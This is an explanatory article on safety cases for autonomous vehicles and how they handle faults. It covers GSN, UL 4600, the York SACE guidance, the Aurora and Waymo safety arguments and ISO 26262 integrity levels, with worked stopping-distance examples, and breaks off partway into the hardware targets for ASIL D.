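# Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems and How They Handle Faults

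## What is a safety case, and why does removing the human operator change it?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. The reader is usually a third party, often a regulator, who has to decide whether the system may operate.

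*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points out that absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case has to persuade someone that the system is safe enough, measured against some notion of tolerable risk. It also has to specify the context, because almost anything becomes dangerous when people use it in the wrong way. Kelly illustrates this by inviting the reader to try arguing for the safety of a house brick. "System" in that definition is a broad term that can mean a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

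Every safety case has three parts. A claim states some property of the system. Evidence is what the case rests on: test results, established science, stated assumptions. The argument links the two, in the scheme of Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Here is an invented example for a slow driverless shuttle:

- Claim: if the front camera fails, the shuttle stops before it hits anything.
- Argument: a separate laser scanner covers the whole stopping distance, and the shuttle brakes as soon as the camera signal disappears.
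- Evidence: records of 200 test runs in which engineers unplugged the camera and measured where the shuttle stopped.

A reviewer could still challenge this argument, because the engineers tested an unplugged camera but not one that keeps sending the same old picture. The reviewer can spot that gap because the argument is written down. In a real safety case, the evidence for one claim is often a smaller claim with its own argument, so the case grows into a hierarchy.

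Companies tend to leave out the argument. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found many with hundreds of pages of analysis but almost no explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess. He concludes that a document called "Safety Case" may not actually be one.

### Naming the device or setting the goal

Safety law can be prescriptive or goal-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the solution, such as fitting a particular device or carrying out a particular check. A goal-based rule specifies the result, such as showing that the risk is acceptable, and leaves the means open. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives a British example of each. Under the Power Press Regulations of 1965, nobody could use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961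 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without specifying which parts or what sort of fence.

An inspector can check prescriptive rules quickly, and many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone ever isolated the cause and suspects that active inspectors had a lot to do with it. But whoever writes such rules must already know the design and its dangers, and with a new kind of machine, the company that builds or runs it usually knows far more than the regulator.

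Safety-case regimes therefore require the company to show that its activity is safe. In the British version, the company identifies what could go wrong and demonstrates that it has reduced the risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", which means that the effort and expense should be in proportion to the risk. An independent regulator challenges the case and can forbid the activity. Once the regulator accepts it, the case in effect becomes a set of prescriptive rules that the company has written for itself, and running the plant in any other way is an offence.

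The nuclear industry adopted safety cases first. Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 made plants obtain a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Offshore oil and gas adopted them only after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The railways followed in 1994, when privatisation had split the network among many companies. A minister told Parliament that each operator had to show that it could control its risks and cooperate with the others, and that the safety regulator accepted the case of the track owner, Railtrack, which in turn accepted those of the train companies (Hansard, 1996).

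Wilkinson thinks the main safety benefit of the cases comes from preparing them. While writing its case, one platform operator discovered long runs of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million to fix this. Wilkinson also reports that some well-run installations had poor cases, and that some poor installations had cases that made them look better than they were.

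Road vehicle regulation is now moving the same way. The United Nations rules for automated driving that diplomats negotiated in 2026 rely more on the safety case, company management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

### The words for what goes wrong

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm under unfavorable conditions. In a presentation on automated driving, the engineering society SAE International gives the examples of a vehicle leaving the roadway, losing traction, or coming too close to an object in its path. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. According to the presentation, the hazards are the same at every level of automation. Removing the driver therefore takes away the person who used to deal with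 most of these hazards, while the hazards themselves remain.

The terms fault, error and failure also need to be distinguished, though they mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A fault is a defect or its cause, such as a corroded connector behind a camera. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, here the computer treating a two-second-old picture as current. A failure is the loss of a required function, in this case detecting a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The chain repeats at each level of the machine, since a failure of the camera is a fault in the car.

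A machine can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera pointed into low sun may miss a pedestrian. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which is a design limit that causes harm although every part works as built. Distinguishing these limits from broken parts matters for evidence, because a camera blinded by low sun will still pass a test for broken parts.

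### The words for who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known as J3016, defines most of the remaining terms but sets no safety requirements.

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. SAE International (2018) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform this entire task on a sustained basis.

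The levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, sort driving features by the role the design gives the human, not by how the human behaves. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. At level 2, the car assists with both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise all the time. At level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. Level 4 is also limited to defined conditions, but no human has to drive to keep the risk down.

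Those "defined conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the designers built the system. A safety case usually holds only inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still apply outside it, and that in a complex environment the system has difficulty detecting that it has left.

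Fallback is what happens when the system has failed or is leaving its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) follows J3016 in describing this as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Usually the vehicle is stopped, preferably out of the way. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. It can also overstate safety, since a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still at high risk of a crash. The UN negotiators have settled on "mitigated risk condition", the wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

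The 2018 edition of J3016 notes that driving and fallback are separate functions, and that a system that can perform the first cannot necessarily perform the second. A car may drive well for a million kilometres and still have no safe way to stop when a part breaks.

### One failed camera, two cars

Suppose a car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h and the camera behind its windscreen freezes.

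The first car has a driver and a level 2 system that helps keep it in its lane. When the car's electronics detect the fault, they turn on a warning lamp and switch off the lane support. The driver is already watching the road, and her eyesight doesn't depend on the camera's cable, power supply or software. She grips the wheel more firmly, checks that nothing is in the way, and decides whether to pull over or drive on to a garage. The electronics' only safety duty is to stop steering or braking based on a bad picture, and they can safely do this by switching off because someone is there to drive.

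The second car is at level 4 and has no driver. If it switched off, it would keep rolling at 14 metres a second with nothing steering it, so it has to do what the woman in the first car did without much thought.

The system must first detect the fault. A dead camera is easy to detect because its data stop. A frozen camera is harder because it keeps sending well-formed images of an empty street, even if the street is no longer empty. Blur poses a different problem. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images among the hardware faults that shift a system's inputs away from its training data. When that happens, the developers' assumptions about how the software will behave no longer hold.

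The driving system must then judge what the car can still do. Radar and laser scanners can measure the distance to the van in front, but they cannot tell a red light from a green one. If no other camera covers the view ahead, the car may be able to creep to the kerb but not to cross the next junction.

Then it has to stop, and here some arithmetic helps. A car moving at speed *v*, which needs a time *t* to detect the fault and then brakes with deceleration *a*, travels a distance of

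*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it comes to rest. Take half a second for detection and fairly gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h the car needs about 39 metres, and the sensors that still work have to see reliably over all of it. From 30 km/h it needs about 16. Now suppose a supplier changes the software that checks the camera, and detection takes a second and a half. The 39 metres become 53. Nobody has touched the brakes or the laser scanner, yet a scanner that was good enough last week may now fall short.

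In this sense, fault handling becomes a property of the whole system. The claim "the car stops safely if the camera fails" depends on detection time, the range of the other sensors, the brakes, and the speed that the operational design domain allows. It also depends on the wiring. If the camera and the laser scanner share a power supply and that supply fails, the car loses both sensors, and the argument no longer holds, however good the scanner is.

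An earlier edition of J3016 (SAE International, 2016) gives an example of how a driverless vehicle should respond to a system failure in a city centre. The vehicle turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for emergency assistance.

Level 3 falls between the two cars. The system detects its own failure and asks the person to take over. It then switches off an appropriate time after the request, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, and the person decides whether and how to stop. Until the person takes the wheel, the car is still driving itself with a broken camera. Some level 3 features can also pull over unaided, but only where there is a clear shoulder.

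A "driverless" vehicle may still involve a human. J3016 allows for a remote driver who temporarily operates the vehicle to deal with a failure. But a remote driver needs a working data link and some time to understand the scene, so the vehicle has to handle the failure by itself at first. A car that keeps going at 50 km/h covers 39 metres in less than three seconds.

### What the missing driver does to the argument

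The safety case for a conventional car can assume that the driver will act. For example, an engineer can write that when the lane support switches off, a lamp comes on and the driver then controls the vehicle. Without a driver, each such assumption must be replaced by a claim about the machine, supported by its own evidence.

This changes the top of the argument, as the University of York template in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* shows (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The template starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits that claim into two branches. One covers operation inside the defined context. The other must show that the system stays sufficiently safe outside it, whether a human has taken control as planned or the system has left the context by accident.

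They do not define "sufficiently safe" and assume that somebody has supplied an acceptable definition. This is a large assumption because, as they acknowledge, people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous machine as from its human-operated equivalent, so matching the safety record of human operators may not be enough.

The York guidance also separates hazardous failures of the design from operation outside the intended context. A dead camera belongs in the first category and a sudden bank of fog in the second. The car may need the same manoeuvre in both cases, but in fog it has to start the manoeuvre even though there is no broken part to detect.

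## How is a safety case for an autonomous system built?

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has described its safety argument as hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. Nobody can follow an argument of that length in continuous prose, so engineers often draw it. Many industries do this with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a language of boxes and arrows that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England publishes the current definition, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). It has six main elements:

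- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, written as a sentence that is either true or false, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures".
- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals below it, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn.
- A solution (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context (a box with rounded ends) gives the scope of a claim or defines its terms. The operational design domain (ODD) usually goes here.
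- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the authors rely on without supporting it.
- A justification (an oval marked J) gives their reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy.

Arrows with solid heads link a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A small hollow diamond under a box marks a claim that still lacks a supporting argument.

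A context or assumption attached to one box also applies to everything below it. If the top goal holds only for dry roads, so does every claim about braking further down, and nobody has to repeat the restriction. But one mistake near the top can undermine many of the claims below it. The GSN standard's example of an assumption is that engineers have identified all credible hazards. If they haven't, much of the testing that relies on this assumption may be irrelevant.

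The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The drawing mainly helps readers challenge the argument. For example, one diagram in the GSN standard shows a machine whose main protection system has a higher integrity grade than its backup, so a reader can ask what justifies those grades.

Teams also reuse arguments. A GSN pattern is an argument with blanks that a team fills in for its own machine. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "pattern" only for a fragment that deals with one recurring problem, and call the blueprint of a whole case a "template". They build their templates from claims, arguments and evidence, the scheme Adelard uses, which is plainer than GSN but produces much the same hierarchy.

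### UL 4600: what the case has to cover

UL 4600, a standard from the American non-profit Underwriters Laboratories (UL), lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. The current version, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It assumes that nobody will intervene during normal operation, but it covers what people contribute at other times, such as during maintenance. UL also has mining machines, farm machines and lightweight drones in mind.

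The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its concrete example, so its lists fit cars and vans best. The second, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, faults, sensors and object tracking. It also added a requirement that an occupant or authorised operator can get out safely on demand. The third edition, published in 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the third edition as the most recent.

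Each requirement has a list of prompts, sorted into four grades. Every safety case must address the mandatory prompts. Developers may leave out a required prompt only if it cannot apply, so the case for a shuttle without radar need not discuss radar. They may depart from a highly recommended prompt if they record a good reason, and recommended prompts are optional. The lists help developers remember what to consider when building a kind of machine that nobody has much experience with.

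The chapter on risk covers faults, hazards and how the developer rates them. The chapter on autonomy functions includes sensors, object tracking and machine learning. The later chapters on the lifecycle also cover refuelling, towing and maintenance, since a driverless vehicle can hurt someone outside normal operation too.

The standard covers fault handling mainly in its chapter on dependability. There, the developer must argue that the vehicle detects and mitigates its faults well enough, whether through redundancy, a degraded mode or a stop. UL cites the lack of a human operator to deal with faults as an example of what the standard had to accommodate. The standard leaves the details to the developer. For example, it sets no time limit for detecting a frozen camera, so each developer has to justify its own.

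The standard as a whole sets no pass/fail criteria for safety performance, no acceptable level of risk and no benchmarks for road tests, and it prescribes no technology. Conformity therefore shows that the developer has addressed the topics the standard covers, but whether the remaining risk is low enough must be judged separately.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, describes two layers of assessment. Experts from the development team assess the technical substance. An assessor, who must be independent but may work for the same company, then audits the case, mainly to check that it is complete and that each claim traces back to its evidence. The company does not have to make the case public. Hawkins and colleagues suggest stricter independence for design reviews of high-risk systems, where the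 reviewers may have to come from another organisation.

### SACE: how to build the argument

The York guidance, known as SACE, is a process of eight stages and 31 activities that runs alongside ordinary safety engineering. The team finishes each stage by filling in a GSN pattern, and goes back to earlier stages whenever it finds something new in a later one.

The team first defines the operating context by writing down what the machine will do by itself and where. York calls this description an "operational domain model", its general name for what the car industry calls an operational design domain (ODD). Choosing the right level of detail is hard. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse an entry, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. The model for an office robot needs to include what the walls are made of, since a laser scanner can miss a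 translucent one. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a complete list of scenarios for an urban street is impossible.

The team next searches for hazardous scenarios. For each decision the machine has to make, they compare the actual situation with the machine's estimate of it. Suppose a car is about to enter a roundabout. If it fails to detect a cyclist, it may drive into him. If it detects a cyclist who isn't there, it stops unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it. The team also includes false alarms like this one, though they are likely to cause less harm.

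The team then writes a safe operating concept, which sets out how the whole vehicle must behave to keep those scenarios under control. It might require the vehicle to keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. Requirements for the braking system come later. The concept also covers faults, using what York calls a reduced operating domain. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed on its short-range sensors and take the passengers somewhere safe. Alternatively, the vehicle can keep the same domain and give up some functions, perhaps all but lane keeping, but that only helps if somebody can take over the rest.

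In two stages, the team breaks these requirements down and turns them into a design, working from the vehicle to its subsystems and their parts. At each level, the team must show that the smaller requirements still capture the intent of the larger ones. The design must handle both unexpected conditions outside the vehicle, such as odd lighting that makes the software detect an object that isn't there, and faults inside it. Redundancy helps with both, but two identical cameras have the same weaknesses, so glare that hits both will make both fail.

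The sixth stage covers hazardous failures, because a design can meet every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous. The team looks for such behaviour at every level of the design. Before anyone has chosen the components, it can use HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask what each guideword on a fixed list would mean for each part of the design. For the software that recognises objects, "less" means it finds fewer objects than there are, "part of" means it sees only part of an object, and "as well as" means it marks an extra area as fit to drive on.

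Hawkins and colleagues suggest additional guidewords for autonomous systems, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The frozen camera from the previous section fits the second, because its picture is plausible but outdated.

Once the team knows the components, it can analyse failures more specifically. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a part, lists the ways it can fail and traces the effects of each failure up to the vehicle. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. York gives the example of a shuttle that uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath. The engineers find that the cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to pedestrians even though no camera is broken. York's "hazardous failures" therefore include functional insufficiencies, which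 many engineers treat separately, and anyone who combines a SACE argument with other standards has to watch for this difference.

For every hazardous failure, the team has to either show that the existing design already handles it or find a mitigation, such as a design change, a limit on where or how the machine operates, or a new safety requirement. After a design change, the team has to repeat the analysis, because an added sensor, for example, can fail in new ways.

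The pattern for this stage has two main claims: the team has correctly identified the hazardous failures, and each of them has an appropriate mitigation. For the second claim, the team must show that each mitigation exists and is sufficient. It is easy to check that there is a laser scanner on the roof, but harder to show that its range is long enough in rain. The pattern also cites the same safety analysis report as evidence that the list of failures is complete and that the mitigations are sufficient. If the people who wrote the report overlooked something, the argument is likely to have the same gap, so it is important that reviewers look for what the report missed.

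The seventh stage covers operation outside the defined context. A vehicle may leave that context without warning, as when a flash flood covers the road. The boundary may also be vague, as for a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow and encounters sleet. In other cases, the vehicle may detect the boundary but have nobody to hand over to, and driving on autonomously may be the safest option left. The team has to support three claims, namely that the vehicle detects when it is leaving its domain, that it stays safe while crossing the boundary, and that it has a strategy for operating outside.

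It can be hard for a vehicle to detect that it has left its operating domain, because it often has no sensor for the condition that defines the boundary. In York's example, a car's domain has a limit on rainfall, and the car treats its automatic wipers' switch to fast wiping as the boundary. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the real limit. Sensors also lag, drift and pick up noise, so designers leave a margin. A drone that may fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. If the wind hovers around the limit, the drone could switch in and out of its domain every few seconds, so it should register an exit quickly but wait before registering a return.

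The team models the crossing with four states, because the machine can be inside or outside its domain and can be operating autonomously or not. Most moves between these states should be safe if the handover works. Leaving the domain while still driving autonomously raises the risk, and the machine should not stay in that state for long. It should never start driving autonomously outside its domain, and if it does, detection or processing has gone wrong.

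How a system should respond outside its intended operating conditions depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can come back up, but a car cannot change the weather and needs another way to reduce the risk. One option is to hand over to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues list several problems with this. Drivers have taken around 35 seconds to bring a car's steering back under stable control. People who rarely take over get out of practice, and they may misunderstand what the machine is doing and override it when it is behaving safely. Fairness is also a concern, because passengers and people on the street bear the risk while engineers decide whether it is acceptable. The guidance therefore requires engineers to document who is prepared to accept which risks.

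The York team revised verification, the eighth stage, more than any other stage in 2026. Testing the real vehicle gives the most direct evidence, but no team can test everything. Simulation covers more situations, provided the simulated world resembles the real one. A mathematical proof covers every case in the model, but the team must also show that the model matches the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using proofs cautiously and always combining them with tests.

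SACE's top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities all take place before deployment, so someone else has to supply the argument for the years after that. SACE also leaves the details of machine-learned components to AMLAS, a companion method from York.

UL 4600 and SACE complement each other. UL 4600 is a broad checklist that includes maintenance, software tools and safety metrics. It has no model safety case, and the unofficial guide describes the creation of examples as an ongoing project. SACE covers fewer subjects, but it gives the order of work and the structure of the argument. A team could build its case with SACE and then go through UL 4600's prompts to find what it had missed. The SACE guidance also refers readers to other such standards.

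Neither of them defines "safe enough". Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Engineers in the field have largely settled on "absence of unreasonable risk", and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends it as the top claim, though someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

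### A town shuttle limited to 40 km/h

The following example is invented. A small driverless shuttle carries passengers on a fixed route through a town at no more than 40 km/h, with no staff on board. It has a front camera, a long-range laser scanner on the roof and short-range sensors around the body. Its ODD includes darkness on lit streets and ordinary rain, and excludes ice, snow and thick fog. The top claim of its safety case is:

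*The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on its route, at up to 40 km/h, for as long as it is in service.*

Four claims support it:

- N (normal operation): the shuttle is acceptably safe when all its parts work and it is inside its ODD.
- F (faults): it stays acceptably safe when a part of it fails.
- O (leaving the ODD): it notices when it is leaving its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition.
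- C (change over time): the other three claims remain true as the software, the vehicle and the town change.

Claims N and O correspond to York's two branches. SACE's argument addresses failures at each level of the design, but here they have their own branch so that they are easier to follow. Claim C fills the gap that SACE leaves after deployment.

The strategy for branch F is to take every failure in the failure analysis and show that the shuttle can deal with it. Written out for the front camera, the branch looks like this:

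- F1: The team has found the failures that could cause harm.
  - Evidence: the failure modes and effects analysis, and the record of an independent review of it.
- F2: If the front camera fails, the shuttle comes to a safe stop without hitting anything.
  - F2.1: The shuttle detects a dead, frozen or blurred picture within half a second.
    - Evidence: the fault-injection report, for which engineers unplugged the camera, fed in old pictures and smeared the lens.
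  - F2.2: The laser scanner can see a child-sized obstacle beyond the distance that the shuttle needs to stop.
    - Evidence: the scanner range report, with tests in rain at 30 metres, and the brake test report.
  - F2.3: No single fault disables both the camera and the scanner.
    - Evidence: the wiring and power analysis, and records of tests in which engineers cut each power supply in turn.
  - F2.4: After the fault, the shuttle slows to 20 km/h, does not enter a junction with traffic lights, and stops at the next suitable place.
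    - Evidence: the survey of stopping places along the route, and logs from the test track.
- F3 onwards: failures of the brakes, the steering, the main computer and so on, each with a hollow diamond until the team has written the argument.

The simpler shuttle argument in the previous section was open to objection because the engineers had only tested an unplugged camera. The fault-injection report removes this objection. The numbers in F2.2 come from the same stopping-distance formula as before. At 40 km/h, with half a second for detection followed by braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 26 metres to stop, so tests at 30 metres leave a small margin of about 4 metres.

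A reviewer can now ask what happens if the camera fails when the shuttle is 15 metres from a traffic light. The scanner cannot detect the light's colour, and the shuttle needs 26 metres to stop, so F2.4 is false as it stands. The team could slow the shuttle to 20 km/h before every set of lights, cutting its stopping distance to about 8 metres. If the camera failed within those last 8 metres, the shuttle would have to cross based on the last good image, which would need its own claim and tests. The team would also have to revisit branch N, since slowing down for a green light may surprise the driver behind.

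The branches also depend on each other in other ways. On ice, the shuttle might brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared and would then need about 47 metres to stop, far more than the range report covers. Claim F2.2 therefore relies on the shuttle staying off icy roads, which branch O covers. If a software update increased detection time to 1.5 seconds, the shuttle would need 37 metres to stop on an ordinary road, so branch C has to show that someone would notice such a change.

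### How Aurora and Waymo divide the top claim

Aurora has published the upper levels of its safety case. It divides the top claim, that its self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", into five subclaims. The first is that the vehicle is proficient, meaning acceptably safe in nominal operation. The second is that it is fail-safe, meaning it remains acceptably safe when faults and failures occur. The third is that the company continuously improves by evaluating and correcting the safety problems it finds. The last two are that the vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the enterprise is trustworthy.

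The fail-safe branch is similar to branch F of the shuttle's safety case. It contains all the fault detection, mitigation and notifications built into the vehicle, according to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021). Aurora assumes that components will occasionally wear out or break early, so the argument concerns how the vehicle responds when they do.

Each branch then splits into increasingly specific claims until the company can attach evidence to them. One claim near the top of the improvement branch is that Aurora measures and analyses safety performance indicators, which show whether a claim still holds in operation. A much lower-level claim is that only qualified vehicle operators can access the vehicles and their keys. Aurora distinguishes between product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, such as an internal audit showing that people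 produced those results rigorously enough. It needs both because a reader has little reason to trust a good result from a sloppy test.

Aurora calls the framework a blueprint and builds a separate safety case from it for each vehicle type, operating domain and kind of operation. When a truck runs without an operator, for instance, the claim about keys no longer applies, and other claims may become relevant. This seems sensible, but it means readers of the published framework cannot tell which claims apply to a particular truck or what evidence supports them.

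The trustworthy branch fits less well with the others. It includes safety culture and external review, which clearly affect whether the other claims are believable. But it also includes public and government engagement, and public approval doesn't make a truck safer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes absence of unreasonable risk as its top goal and splits it by the source of the hazard, as described in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Architectural hazards come from how the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from other aspects of running the service, such as badly secured cargo. Waymo presents its claims in tables, written in ordinary language.

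In this scheme, faults don't have their own branch. Waymo instead treats the distinction between normal and degraded operation as one of five dimensions along which it checks whether it has covered the behavioural hazards. Other dimensions include how severe the harm could be and whether the vehicle started the conflict or responded to it. Favarò and colleagues point out that an electronic malfunction can cause a behavioural hazard, so the categories overlap. The advantage is that the team has to consider degraded driving in every kind of situation, but Aurora's version is easier to use for an outsider who wants to know what happens when a camera fails.

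Waymo also separates the safety case from the decision to release a new version of the system. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company documents and tests its methods in the safety case, and applies them to a particular combination of software, vehicle and place when deciding on a release. The paper lists twelve criteria for that decision but leaves out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

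One of the twelve criteria, system safety, covers malfunctions and functional insufficiencies together. Another, impeded progress, covers unnecessary stops, slow driving and "strandings", in which someone has to fetch the vehicle. The reviewers compare the predicted rates of these events with a target. They also look at delays to other traffic, stops near fast roads and the collisions those stops might cause. A shuttle that stopped whenever its camera flickered might do very well on branch F but still fail the impeded progress criterion.

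## What do functional-safety standards cover, and where do they stop?

A company writing a safety case for a driverless vehicle can use as evidence a lot of the analyses and test records it produces by following existing car industry standards. These standards cover dangerous faults and, more recently, dangerous design limits. But the older ones were written for cars with a driver, which limits what a company can claim from having followed them.

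Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it and applies to any industry. Engineers work out how much a safety function must reduce a risk, then assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 means less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 less than one in 100 million, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Steering failures are counted per hour because steering is in use for the whole trip. A fire-suppression system may go unused for years, so engineers count failures per use for functions like this. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) puts the dividing line for low demand at one use a year.

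### From a hazard to an integrity level

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It does not cover how well a system performs when it works as designed, and it covers fire or electric shock only when a malfunction directly causes them.

Engineers first describe the system, which the standard calls the "item", and its functions. They then look for ways each function could go wrong. A US government research centre did this for a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, in NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018). The researchers listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "incorrect direction" and "locked function". A locked function, for example, means the computer keeps commanding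 the same steering force wherever the car is in the lane. This produced 153 malfunctions, and NHTSA reports that 113 could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle, such as leaving the road because the system steered too much or too little.

Next, the engineers combine each hazard with the situations in which it might occur. The lane-centering study used 48 of these, which differed in speed, type of road, manoeuvre and whether pedestrians were present. Each combination gets three ratings:

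- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. S3 means injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the situation occurs. E4 means on almost every trip, or for more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99 drivers in 100 would manage it, at C2 at least 90, and at C3 fewer than that.

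Together, the ratings give the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the company must control the hazard. The standard has a table for this, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. If the total is below 7 or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

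Suppose a car is on a country road when its lane-centering computer starts to steer it gently towards oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill, so severity is S3, and cars spend a lot of time on such roads, so exposure is E4. If a driver has her hands on the wheel and can easily overpower the system, controllability is C1. The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. If the car has no driver, controllability is C3, so the sum is 10 and the same hazard is ASIL D.

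Adding the numbers works because each step in a rating stands for roughly a factor of ten. The underlying calculation is a multiplication, which Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, write out for short-lived situations such as a car cutting in:

*injury rate* = (*λ*ₛ · *p*_b) · *p*_c · *p*ᵢ

Here *λ*ₛ is how often the situation occurs, *p*_b is the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, *p*_c is the probability that this leads to a collision, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the collision injures someone. Exposure, controllability and severity correspond to *λ*ₛ, *p*_c and *p*ᵢ. If a driver prevents 99 collisions out of 100, *p*_c is 0.01. Without a driver, *p*_c is close to 1, so the system has to behave dangerously a hundred times less often to keep the injury rate the same. This corresponds to moving from ASIL B to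 ASIL D, which is two steps of a factor of ten each.

Removing the driver also means that functional-safety requirements apply to hazards that engineers could previously leave to quality management. In the table in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a common situation in which only minor injuries are likely gets no ASIL at C1 but ASIL B at C3.

For lane centering, NHTSA found hazards between ASIL B and ASIL D when an attentive driver was supervising. Every hazard was ASIL D at levels 3 to 5, and also at level 2 if the design allowed the driver's attention to wander, so the ASIL is less useful there for deciding which hazards deserve the most work.

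The ratings also depend on the driver in less obvious ways. According to the study, a brake fault that pulls the car sideways may get a lower ASIL than a steering fault with the same effect, because the driver can still steer against the pull. In a driverless car, the automated driving system (ADS) has to do that steering, and someone has to show that it can.

For each hazard, the engineers then write a safety goal, such as preventing excessive steering, and give the goal the worst rating that the hazard received in any situation. The more detailed requirements all follow from these goals. The lane-centering study derived 47 such requirements from its analysis and added 26 more.

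### What ASIL D requires of hardware and software

Electronic parts fail at random, so ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Suppose all the safety-related parts of a steering controller have a combined failure rate of 1,000 FIT. Three targets apply at ASIL D:

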